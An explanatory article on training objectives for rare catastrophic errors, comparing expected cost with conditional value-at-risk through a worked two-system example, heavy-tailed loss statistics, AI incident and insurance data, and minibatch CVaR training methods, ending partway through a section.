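# Minimizing Average Cost or Tail Risk: Training Objectives for Rare Catastrophic Errors

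## Average cost and tail risk in one worked example

Training a machine-learning system means adjusting its parameters to reduce its losses. Each case has a loss, a number that is low when the system's output is good and high when it is bad. A training set yields thousands or millions of losses, and the developer must choose how to combine them into a single number to minimize, called the training objective. The usual choice is the average of all the losses. An alternative, borrowed from finance, is the average over only the worst few percent of cases, called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) or the superquantile.

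The two objectives can select different systems when most of a system's mistakes hardly matter but a rare one kills someone or ruins a company. An invented example with two systems shows how.

### Expected cost

An average of losses measures harm only if each loss reflects how bad the error was. For classification, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) starts from a cost matrix, a table with one entry for every pairing of a predicted class with a true class. The best prediction for a case is the one with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of its costs under each possible true class, weighted by the probability of that class. This can make it right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may do well to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate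 one annoys a customer. Elkan also mentions costs other than money, such as wasted time and the severity of an illness.

Once the loss L includes a cost weight of this kind, expected cost is the average loss over the whole population of cases. If a loss of c₁ occurs with probability p₁, a loss of c₂ with probability p₂, and so on, then

expected cost = E[L] = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, so training works from a sample. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui (2022), in *Superquantile-based learning*, describe as the classical approach to supervised learning, picks the parameters w with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

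minimize over w: (1/n) × [L₁(w) + L₂(w) + … + Lₙ(w)]

Here Lᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, and every example has the same weight, 1/n.

In this example, two systems, A and B, do the same job. A correct output has a cost of 0, a minor error has a cost of 1, and a catastrophic error has a cost of 1,000.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 94.99% | 84% |
| Minor errors (cost 1) | 5% | 16% |
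| Catastrophic errors (cost 1,000) | 0.01% | none |
| Expected cost | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The expected cost of A is 0.05 × 1 + 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and that of B is 0.16 × 1 = 0.16. A's is lower, so ERM would return A if it chose between these two candidates using a sample that matched the true rates.

### Why anyone doubts the average

A's catastrophic errors occur in only one case out of 10,000 but make up two thirds of its expected cost, so the average does count them. The doubt is about whether avoiding minor errors should offset them. Over a million cases, A makes 100 catastrophic errors and 50,000 minor ones, while B makes no catastrophic errors and 160,000 minor ones. A's catastrophes add 100,000 units of cost, but it saves 110,000 by making fewer minor errors, so its total is 10,000 lower than B's. Dividing A's total by a million cases, 949,900 of which had no error, gives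 an average of 0.15, and a reader who sees only that figure can't tell that it includes losses of 1,000.

Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, argue that anyone who uses an algorithm that minimizes expected loss has made an implicit value judgement about how to penalize typical mistakes relative to atypical but egregious ones. They want users to make that judgement openly and be able to change it. Soma and Yoshida (2020), in *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk*, give a more practical reason for caution, which is that some losses end the process. A bankrupt firm or a wrecked robot cannot carry on, so there are no later cases to make up for the disaster. This reason applies less well to a diagnostic classifier, which will still be there for the next patient after a serious error, so the case for caution has to rest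 on the harm to the patient. There is a separate dispute about whether B is the better choice when a loss of 1,000 accurately reflects the harm of a catastrophe.

### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Write α for the fraction of cases, counted from the highest loss down, that make up the tail. (Many papers use α or β for 1 − α, so that their CVaR at the 99% level is the CVaR at α = 1%.) Value-at-risk (VaR) is the threshold where the tail begins, the smallest amount that the loss exceeds in at most a fraction α of cases:

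VaR_α = the smallest t for which P(L > t) ≤ α

At α = 1%, the VaR of system A is 1, because its loss exceeds 0 in 5.01% of cases, more than the 1% allowed, and exceeds 1 in only 0.01%. The VaR of system B is also 1, so VaR at this level does not separate the two systems. Raising the loss per catastrophe to a million would still leave A's VaR at 1. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, describe this as a general property of VaR, which stays the same however large the losses beyond it grow.

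CVaR takes in those losses, because it is the average loss over the whole of the worst α fraction:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × [ E(L · 1{L > VaR_α}) + (α − P(L > VaR_α)) × VaR_α ]

The symbol 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the first term in the brackets adds up the losses above the threshold, each multiplied by its probability. The second term fills the rest of the tail with losses exactly at the threshold. Counting cases is an easier way to get the same result. The worst 1% of a million cases is 10,000 cases. For A, these are the 100 catastrophes and 9,900 of the minor errors, whose losses total 109,900 and average 10.99. For B, they are all minor errors, with an average loss of 1. Minimizing the CVaR at α = 1% therefore selects B.

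The answer depends on the second term because A makes 50,000 minor errors per million cases, all of the same size, and only 9,900 of them fit into the tail. Many papers avoid such ties by working with losses that vary continuously, for which CVaR is the mean of all losses at or above VaR. Soma and Yoshida define it that way, but their formula would give 2.99 for A because it would average over every error the system makes. Holland and Haress, who state the continuity assumption explicitly, divide the total loss at or above VaR by α. The two systems don't meet that assumption, and the expression gives 15 for A and 16 for B, which reverses the ranking. Sarykalin and colleagues warn against the shortcut and write CVaR for tied losses as a weighted average of VaR and the mean loss beyond it. For A that is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, which again gives 10.99.

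### Where the ranking switches

At α = 100%, the tail is the whole population, so CVaR equals the expected cost, and A's is lower. At α = 1%, B has the lower CVaR, so the ranking must change somewhere between the two levels.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 | B |
| 0.1% | 100.9 | 1 | B |
| 1% | 10.99 | 1 | B |
| 5% | 3.00 | 1 | B |
| 10% | 1.50 | 1 | B |
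| 15% | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.32 | A |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.16 | A |

Between α = 0.01% and α = 5.01%, A's tail consists of all its catastrophes and some of its minor errors, and its CVaR is 1 + 0.0999/α. Above 5.01%, the tail contains all of A's errors plus some correct outputs, which have zero cost, so its CVaR is 0.15/α. B's tail contains only minor errors up to α = 16%, so its CVaR is 1 over that range. The two CVaRs are equal when 0.15/α = 1, which is at α = 15%. B has the lower CVaR for any smaller tail fraction, and A has the lower CVaR for any larger one.

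The tail objective can also ignore how often a model makes minor errors. At α = 1%, B's CVaR would still be 1 if B made a minor error on every case. If a catastrophe had cost c instead of 1,000, A's CVaR at α = 1% would be 0.99 + 0.01c, which is above 1 whenever c is above 1. B would therefore have the lower CVaR even if A's worst errors were only twice as bad as its minor ones, although B makes errors about three times as often.

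### From finance to machine learning

CVaR began as a tool for investors, who already used VaR but had two problems with it. The VaR of two portfolios together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs, and VaR is hard to minimize because it can have many local minima. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999; published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000) gave a practical way to minimize CVaR that also yields VaR. They acknowledged similar measures in earlier work on stochastic programming (optimization under uncertainty). The levels they named as common correspond to α = 10%, 5% and 1%, and B ranks ahead of A at all three. They also proved that when losses follow a normal distribution and the required return is a binding constraint, minimizing CVaR selects the same portfolio as minimizing variance. This result does not apply to A, whose losses are far from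 normal because nearly all are zero and a few are 1,000. The 1999 definition assumed continuous losses, and Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) extended it to cases with ties in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*.

Machine learning researchers soon adopted the measure. *A Linear Classification Model Based on Conditional Geometric Score* (Gotoh and Takeda, 2004) based a two-class classifier on it. *ν-Support Vector Machine as Conditional Value-at-Risk Minimization* (Takeda and Sugiyama, 2008) showed that an existing method, the extended ν-support vector machine, already minimized CVaR. The loss here is how far a training example lies on the wrong side of the dividing boundary, and the method's parameter ν is the tail fraction. In 2022, Laguel and colleagues listed uses in fairness, in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and in federated learning,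 where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

### What the example takes for granted

The comparison of A and B assumed exact costs, correct labels and known error rates. Real projects rarely have any of them.

A's lead in expected cost disappears if a catastrophe costs 1,100 instead of 1,000, and few people could justify a disaster's estimated cost to within 10%. Published costs can be wrong by more than that. Elkan examines a well-known German dataset of loan applicants whose cost matrix assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to everything else. Refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal ought to be equal. They are 1 and 0 because the 1 is a missed profit, measured from a different baseline than the other entries. Elkan compares two groups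 of four customers whose outcomes leave the bank's assets 8 units apart, but the published matrix gives a difference of 6.

Both measures are sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose that one label in 10,000 in B's test data is wrong, and that each wrong label makes a correct output look like a catastrophe. B's expected cost rises from 0.16 to 0.26. Its CVaR at α = 1% rises from 1 to 10.99, the same as A's, although B has never made a catastrophic error. Sarykalin and colleagues recommend CVaR when extreme losses are estimated correctly, and say that VaR, which disregards those losses, may do better when they are poorly estimated.

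A system with a low CVaR may also still make catastrophic errors. B has no catastrophes, and its CVaR at α = 1% is 1. A third system that was correct every time except for one catastrophe in 100,000 cases would have the same CVaR, since its worst 1% would average 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. A buyer could not tell the two systems apart from this figure alone.

A tester has to estimate the error rates from data. Suppose the tester draws 10,000 independent cases to measure A. The chance that they contain no catastrophe is about 37%. If A's minor errors occur at their true rate in that sample, its measured average is 0.05, less than a third of B's, and its measured CVaR at α = 1% equals B's. The chance of two or more catastrophes is about 26%, and with two, A's measured average is 0.25, well above B's.

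## What heavy-tailed harm does to an average computed from data

A sample of 10,000 cases can easily miss all of System A's catastrophes because they are rare, but enough data solves that problem. A different problem arises when losses have no upper limit. Extreme losses may then be so frequent for their size that the sample average becomes accurate very slowly as data accumulate, or never settles. Such losses are called heavy-tailed.

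### Rare losses of limited size

System A's losses have a standard deviation of about 10, nearly all of it due to the catastrophes. The average of n independent cases therefore has a standard error (its typical distance from the true mean) of 10/√n, which is 0.10 for 10,000 cases and 0.01 for a million. A's expected cost is only 0.01 below B's, so even a million cases aren't enough to rank the two systems reliably. With four million, the gap would be two standard errors. Testing on that scale is expensive, but a developer can work out in advance how many cases are needed, because no loss exceeds 1,000.

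Training adds a selection effect. Suppose a developer has ten candidate systems, all with A's true error rates, whose catastrophes fall on different inputs. In a training sample of 10,000 cases, the chance that at least one candidate has no catastrophe is 99%. ERM then returns such a candidate, with a measured average near 0.05 and an expected cost of 0.15. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi, 2015) uses a simple bound on the damage. If e is the largest gap between any candidate's measured average and its expected cost, the chosen candidate's expected cost is at most 2e above the best available.

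### The tail index

The Pareto distribution is the simplest model of a loss without an upper limit. If m is the smallest possible loss, then

P(L > x) = (m/x)^a for every x ≥ m

The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Each time a loss threshold rises tenfold, losses above it become 1,000 times rarer when a = 3, but only ten times rarer when a = 1. Papers on power laws often report the exponent of the probability density instead, which is a + 1.

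The mean is finite only when a is above 1, and it then equals am/(a − 1). We can show this by dividing the losses into bands, from m to 10m, 10m to 100m, and so on. Losses in each band are ten times larger than in the band before and 10^a times rarer, so each band adds 10^(1−a) times as much to the mean as the one before. At a = 1.5 this factor is 0.32, so the contributions have a finite sum. At a = 1 every band adds the same amount, and the sum grows without limit. The variance depends on squared losses, for which the factor is 10^(2−a), so it is infinite whenever a is 2 or less.

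| Tail index a | Losses above 100m | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.5m | 0.75m² |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 3m | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1 in 158 | 11m | infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.53 | 1 in 11 | infinite | infinite |

### Why a typical average is too low

When a is between 1 and 2, the mean exists, but much of it comes from losses that most samples don't contain. If a = 1.1 and m = 1, the true mean is 11. In half of all samples of 10,000 cases, the largest loss is below about 6,000, and the mean of the sample averages is about 6.4. In the other half, it is about 15.6, mainly because a few of those samples contain an enormous loss.

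The average is still unbiased, meaning that its mean over all possible samples is 11. But most testers draw only one sample, and most samples have an average below 11. For large samples from a Pareto distribution with a between 1 and 2, the chance that the average is below the true mean approaches 1/a, which is 67% for a = 1.5 and 91% for a = 1.1. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the pattern with a line of people whose heights follow a power law. Someone walking along it would pass long runs of short people and then, rarely, a person tall enough to shift the average of everyone measured so far.

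More data help, but at a slower rate than usual. Suppose that the mean of L^(1+λ) is finite for some λ between 0 and 1, which statisticians call a finite (1+λ)-th moment. The guaranteed error of the average then shrinks in proportion to

n^(−λ/(1+λ))

With λ = 1, the variance is finite and the error shrinks at the rate 1/√n, so halving it takes 4 times the data. With λ = 0.5, the exponent is −1/3 and halving the error takes 8 times the data. With λ = 0.1, it takes 2,048 times the data. For a Pareto loss with tail index a, λ can be anything below a − 1, so the last two cases correspond roughly to tail indices of 1.5 and 1.1.

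A tail objective has the same problem. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) derives the same exponent for CVaR, with an extra factor of 1/α. It also proves a matching lower bound, so no learning method can achieve a better exponent from the moment assumption alone.

### Robust estimates of the mean

Statisticians have designed estimators that, unlike the plain average, limit the influence of extreme values, and for heavy-tailed losses these have much better guarantees.

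Truncation is the most direct method. One version replaces every loss above a level T with T. Mulumudi and colleagues set T = (Mn)^(1/(1+λ)), where M is an upper bound on the (1+λ)-th moment and n is the sample size, so T rises and the distortion shrinks as the sample grows. Another version, one of four estimators that Holland and Haress compare, counts any value outside limits set by quantiles of the data as zero.

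Catoni's estimator reduces the influence of large losses gradually. It is the value μ that solves

φ(s(L₁ − μ)) + φ(s(L₂ − μ)) + … + φ(s(Lₙ − μ)) = 0

where φ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and φ(−x) = −φ(x). Near zero, φ(x) is almost equal to x, so ordinary losses count in full. For large x it grows only logarithmically. The scale s depends on the sample size, the confidence required and an upper bound v on the variance. Brownlees and colleagues quote Catoni's result that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the error is at most about √(2v·log(1/δ)/n) in large samples. At 99.9% confidence that is 3.9 standard errors. Chebyshev's inequality, the standard guarantee for a plain average when only the variance is known to be finite, gives 31.6.

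The median-of-means estimator splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. It needs no bound on the variance and works even when the variance is infinite, as long as some moment above the first is finite.

Brownlees and colleagues use Catoni's estimator to estimate each model's mean loss, then choose the model with the lowest estimate instead of the lowest average loss. The main term of their error bound is comparable to the one for bounded losses, and they note that no such bound can hold for ordinary ERM under heavy tails. The robust method also did better in their simulations of regression and k-means clustering (sorting points into groups around k centers). The theory requires a single known bound on the variance that holds for every candidate model.

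For costly errors, however, these estimators have a serious drawback, because they achieve stability by discounting the losses that the cost weights were meant to emphasize. For System A, with 10,000 cases and 99.9% confidence, median-of-means uses seven blocks. Unless at least four of them contain a catastrophe, the median block has none and the estimate is about 0.05. That happens in more than 98% of samples, whereas a plain average misses catastrophes only in the 37% of samples that contain none. Catoni's estimator, with its scale set for the same confidence, counts a catastrophic loss of 1,000 as about 650, so a sample with one catastrophe would give 0.115 instead of 0.15.

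Neither result violates a guarantee. The bound that Holland and Haress give for median-of-means allows an error of up to 0.93 here, several times A's whole expected cost. The guarantees limit an estimate's error, which is useful when extreme values are mostly noise. When the extreme values are real harm, an estimator that reliably gives about 0.05 is less useful than the plain average, which sometimes gives 0.05 and sometimes 0.25 but would converge on the true cost with repeated testing.

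Such estimators are still needed when CVaR replaces the mean. Holland and Haress (2021), in *Spectral risk-based learning using unbounded losses*, point out that simple estimates of CVaR have extremely high variance under heavy tails. The same is true of spectral risks, a wider family of objectives that give more weight to larger losses.

### When the mean is infinite

If expected cost is infinite, CVaR is infinite as well, whatever the tail fraction. The losses outside the tail are all at or below VaR, so

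E[L] ≤ α × CVaR_α + (1 − α) × VaR_α

VaR is always finite, so average cost can be infinite only if CVaR is. For a Pareto loss with tail index a, CVaR is a/(a − 1) times VaR, which is 3 times VaR at a = 1.5 and 11 times at a = 1.1. When a is 1 or less, both average cost and CVaR are infinite, so neither can rank two systems with such tails, although VaR still can.

Any finite sample still has a finite average, but that average keeps growing as the sample grows. At a = 0.53, ten times as much data typically gives an average nearly eight times as high.

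Clauset analyzed the battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He fitted a power law to the 51 wars with at least 7,061 deaths and obtained a density exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07, which is a tail index of 0.53. The index's whole error range is far below 1, so the fitted distribution has an infinite mean. The data were consistent with the power law in a goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.78), but a test on 51 points can't establish that the same law continues beyond the largest war on record.

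The raw figures also show how much one event can affect an average. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. The Second World War alone adds about 175,000 deaths to the average over all 95 wars. The 38 interstate wars since 1946 averaged 93,334 deaths, so an average computed only from those wars would be about half of what the Second World War adds to the full average.

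A long quiet period is therefore weak evidence that the danger has fallen. Clauset counted 19 wars with at least 26,625 battle deaths from 1823 to 1939, and only five from 1940 to 2003. He simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and about 62% of them contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the one after 1939. He estimated that the postwar pattern would have to last roughly another century to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

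The 2025 study also suggests how such a tail arises. Clauset and colleagues modeled each year's deaths as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor, and measured 1,415 of these factors in civil wars from 1946 to 2008. Tenfold and even hundredfold increases were about as likely as equally large decreases. Repeated multiplication can turn a small conflict into an enormous one. But civil wars tended to de-escalate once they became very large, and there are fewer huge civil wars in the record than huge interstate ones. So the tail depends partly on whether something limits the damage as it grows, and an exponent measured for one kind of harm may not fit another.

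Other harms have similar distributions. Clauset cites earlier findings that power laws describe the sizes of earthquakes, forest fires, floods, riots and terrorist attacks well. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) finds an approximate power-law tail in the number of electricity outages per event.

### What a cap on harm changes

No real harm is infinite, since a war can't kill more people than are alive. With a cap C, the mean and the variance are both finite, and the average eventually improves at the usual 1/√n rate. For a below 1, the mean of a Pareto loss capped at C is

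m × [(C/m)^(1−a) − a] / (1 − a)

With Clauset's fit (m = 7,061 and a = 0.53), this formula gives a mean of about 570,000 deaths for wars above the threshold if no war could be deadlier than the Second World War. If the only limit were a world population of eight billion, the mean would be about 10.5 million. The same data support both figures, which differ only because of the assumed cap. The fit implies that about one in 1,600 wars above the threshold would reach the higher cap, and the record contains only 51 wars above the threshold. The average would start improving at the usual rate only after far more wars than the historical record can contain.

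It also matters whose loss has the cap. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, price insurance for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or databases. If an agent does damage S, and the contract has a deductible D and a limit C, the insurer's payment (before the customer's agreed share and a discount for uncertain attribution) is

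min(max(S − D, 0), C)

The limit gives the insurer a finite expected loss. The damage above C still happens, and someone else bears it.

A cost table for training has the same effect. Assigning 1,000 to every catastrophe bounds the loss and makes all its averages finite. But the developer still has to choose that one number to represent catastrophes that may range from a lost contract to a mass-casualty accident. If their true sizes have a tail index below 1, there is no finite average to enter in the table, so choosing 1,000 amounts to choosing a cap on how much harm to count.

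### What is known about AI incidents

As of October 2026, there appears to be no reliable estimate of the tail index for harm done by AI systems, mainly because incident records rarely measure harm in units such as money or deaths.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates severity on an ordered scale from 0 to 5. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed its 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5. Estimating a tail index requires the sizes of the losses, which can't be recovered from these ratings, since a loss rated 5 could be ten times or ten thousand times as large as one rated 4. Giudici and colleagues therefore use measures that depend on the ratings' order and frequency.

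Incident records for self-driving vehicles have the same weakness. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the vehicle incidents were negligible or minor and only three were substantial, too few to infer anything about the shape of the tail.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measured errors under test conditions instead. He put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight language models, and other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a confident fabrication). A stretched exponential, which can fall more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law, was the best fit for 13 models. A truncated power law was best for four and an exponential for the other four, while a pure power law was best for none. Wang notes that because the scale ends at 4, the data can't support claims about how the tail continues. The scores also measure how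 wrong an answer is, not how much harm it does, and an invented court ruling may do no harm if nobody relies on it.

Wang's results suggest that predicting rare disasters from common mistakes can underestimate them. He fitted each model's errors on easy questions and used the fit to predict its number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions ranked the models with some success (a rank correlation of 0.44), but 17 of the 21 were too low and none was too high. Hard questions raised the rate of errors at every level of severity, and this increase could not be seen in the data from easy questions. The study is a single-author preprint, and its model rankings changed greatly when he merged the nine severity levels into fewer.

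*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news coverage of AI risks, reports a power-law exponent of about 2.53 for the number of news reports per incident. This exponent doesn't measure harm, though it is easy to mistake for one that does. Press attention may follow severity loosely, but a harmless embarrassment can attract hundreds of articles.

Insurers have the strongest reason to collect data on monetary losses, but they have little so far. Xu and colleagues had to assume the severities in their model because no claims histories for AI agents exist yet. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, estimate that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, but call the data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions. They also see signs that the worst losses are growing. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and in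 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed". The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the question. Growth in the worst losses is also weak evidence by itself, because the largest loss on record tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the distribution stays the same.

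Losses from AI may also be correlated, which separately makes any average less reliable. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a fault in one model can reach all its users at once, and that the number of users puts no clear limit on the total loss because it keeps growing. Xu and colleagues show that if a shared failure occurs with probability q and raises everyone's expected loss by d, the variance of the average loss never falls below q(1 − q)d², however many customers an insurer adds. A million cases that all depend on the same model version can therefore be much less informative than a million independent ones. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds that AI catastrophes have not been frequent enough to provide the loss data needed to estimate this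 dependence, and suggests borrowing figures from cloud outages and faulty software updates.

Without data, the case for heavy tails in AI harm rests on theory and analogy. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) analyzes systems that change abruptly when some quantity passes a threshold, and works out when random fluctuations near the threshold would produce heavy-tailed damage. Whether real AI systems meet those conditions is unknown. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) proposes starting from the known failure record of a similar machine without AI, and adding a small probability of a loss drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts would choose both that probability and the heaviness of the tail, and revise them as failures occur. Their choices would largely determine the estimated average loss. For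 example, lowering the tail index of a Pareto loss from 1.5 to 1.1 raises its mean from 3 to 11 times the minimum loss, and experts could not tell from a few years of incident data which value was right.

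## How conditional value-at-risk and its relatives are computed and trained

Computing CVaR from its definition means first finding VaR, the threshold where the tail begins, and then averaging the losses beyond it. This is easy for a finished system but awkward in training, because every change to the model changes the losses and may move the threshold. The method Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 combines the two steps into one.

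Ten losses are enough to check the formulas: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 20. Their mean is 3. At α = 0.2, the tail is the two largest losses, so CVaR is (5 + 20)/2 = 12.5.

### The threshold formula

Take any number η as a trial threshold and define

F(η) = η + (1/α) × E[max(L − η, 0)]

The expectation is the average excess, where the excess is the amount by which a loss exceeds η, or zero if the loss is below η. The smallest value of F is the CVaR.

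To see why, raise η by a small amount. The first term rises by that amount. The excess of every case above η falls by the same amount, so the second term falls by P(L > η)/α times as much. The slope of F is therefore

1 − P(L > η)/α

This is negative while more than a fraction α of cases lie above η, and positive once fewer do. F is therefore lowest at VaR. Setting η = VaR gives

VaR_α + (1/α) × [E(L · 1{L > VaR_α}) − P(L > VaR_α) × VaR_α]

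which is the definition of CVaR with its terms rearranged, including the term that handles ties.

For the ten losses at α = 0.2, F(η) is η plus half the total excess:

| η | Losses above η | Total excess | F(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 30 | 15 |
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 21 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 15 |

The minimum is 12.5, as expected. F is flat from 2 to 5 because exactly two of the ten losses lie above any threshold in that range. VaR is 2, the left end of the range.

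F is η plus an average over cases, so a developer can minimize it over the model's parameters and η together with much the same methods as for an ordinary average loss. If each loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is a global one), F is convex in the parameters and η jointly. The loss is convex for logistic regression but not for neural networks.

### The reweighting view

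CVaR is also the answer to a different problem. Suppose an adversary may reweight the n cases to make the average loss as high as possible, but may not raise any weight above 1/α times its original value of 1/n. Then

CVaR_α = the maximum of q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + … + qₙLₙ, where the weights sum to 1 and each qᵢ is between 0 and 1/(αn)

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes the average loss under the worst reweighting within some limit, and CVaR is DRO with the limit described above. Later guarantees about subgroups and shifted data depend on this connection.

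The adversary maximizes the weighted average by giving the largest loss as much weight as the cap allows, then the next largest, until the weights sum to 1. For the ten losses, the cap is 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.5, so the losses of 20 and 5 get 0.5 each and the average is 12.5. At α = 0.25, the cap is 0.4, so those two losses get 0.4 each and the loss of 2 gets the remaining 0.2. The average is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 10.4.

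A short argument connects the two formulas. For any permitted weights and any η,

q₁L₁ + … + qₙLₙ = η + q₁(L₁ − η) + … + qₙ(Lₙ − η) ≤ F(η)

The equality holds because the weights sum to 1. The inequality holds because F replaces negative differences with zero and gives every positive one the largest permitted weight. So no permitted reweighting can produce an average loss above F, whatever the threshold. The adversary can reach 12.5 and F can fall to 12.5, so 12.5 is both the adversary's maximum and the minimum of F.

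### Training on the whole dataset

Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), in *Superquantiles at Work*, derive the gradient of CVaR, the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. Only the cases with the largest losses contribute. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the current model on all n training examples and record the losses.
2. Find the threshold VaR. A selection algorithm does this in time proportional to n, without sorting the whole list.
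3. Give each case above the threshold a weight of 1/(αn), share any weight left over among cases exactly at the threshold, and give the rest zero.
4. Add up the cases' gradients with these weights, and move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

With the ten losses, a step uses only the cases with losses of 5 and 20, each weighted one half instead of the one tenth it has under ERM. Suppose the step cuts the loss of 20 to 4 but raises the loss of 2 to 6. CVaR falls from 12.5 to 5.5, and the next step trains on the cases with losses of 6 and 5 and leaves out the case that had been the worst.

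Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues illustrate the result with a small regression problem in which 80% of the points follow one curve and 20% follow another. Training on CVaR at α = 10% instead of the average squared error improved the fit on the worst points by fitting most points less closely. The 95th percentile of the prediction errors fell from 24.0 to 17.8, but the mean error rose from 7.2 to 10.6 and even the 80th percentile rose from 9.7 to 13.9.

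### Why minibatches cause trouble

Calculating every loss before each step takes too much compute for large models, so developers train on minibatches, small random samples of the data. At α = 1%, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 tail cases on average, and 53% of batches contain none.

One way to use such batches is to keep a single threshold η for the whole dataset. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning* (Curi, Levy and colleagues, 2020) points out that only a fraction α of the cases then have a nonzero gradient, which the formula multiplies by 1/α, here 100. The gradient is right on average but extremely noisy, since more than half of the steps leave the model unchanged and most of the others depend on one or two cases.

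The other way is to compute CVaR within each batch. When the tail of a batch holds 0.64 of a case, the cap on a weight exceeds 1, so all the weight goes to the largest loss in the batch, even if that loss is far from the tail of the full dataset.

The batch value is also too low on average, because each batch uses the threshold that minimizes its own F, while the true CVaR uses one threshold for all the data. Choosing the thresholds separately can only lower the average. For example, if a batch is five cases drawn at random, with replacement, from the ten losses, its CVaR at α = 0.2 is its largest loss. That averages about 10.0, compared with the true CVaR of 12.5.

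Rare catastrophes make this worse. System A makes a catastrophic error costing 1,000 in one case out of 10,000, and its CVaR at α = 1% is 10.99. Estimates of that CVaR from batches of 64 average about 7.3. Only about one batch in 157 contains a catastrophe, and in nearly all the others A looks no worse than System B, which never makes a catastrophic error.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, bound the error. If all losses lie between 0 and B, and a batch has m cases, the batch CVaR falls short of the true one on average by at most a constant times

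B × min(1, 1/√(αm))

The variance of the batch gradient is at most a constant times 1/(αm). Both bounds depend on αm, the expected number of tail cases in a batch, which is 100 for a batch of 10,000 at α = 1%. The shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/m, if the losses are spread out without large gaps. But Levy and colleagues prove that the slower rate can't be improved for losses that take only two values, and A's losses are close to that.

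The bias mattered much less in their experiments. They trained linear models to classify digits and ImageNet photographs, and found that using batch CVaR introduced negligible error even with batches of 10. In *Superquantile-based learning*, Laguel and colleagues ran a similar test on digits at α = 20% and found that minibatch training ended at a worse value than a method using all the data. They attribute the gap to bias. But batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 gave much the same result, even though the bound on the bias is ten times smaller at 1,000 than at 10. Gradient noise or the schedule of step sizes may explain the gap better. Neither experiment included errors as rare and severe as A's.

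### Better ways to train on samples

Updating η along with the model removes the downward bias, because η then accumulates information from many batches. Each update follows the slope of F estimated from the current batch. At α = 1%, with batches of 64 and a step size s, η falls by s when no loss exceeds it and rises by 0.56s when one does. The rises and falls cancel on average when 1% of cases have losses above η. But a batch without tail cases still provides no gradient for the model.

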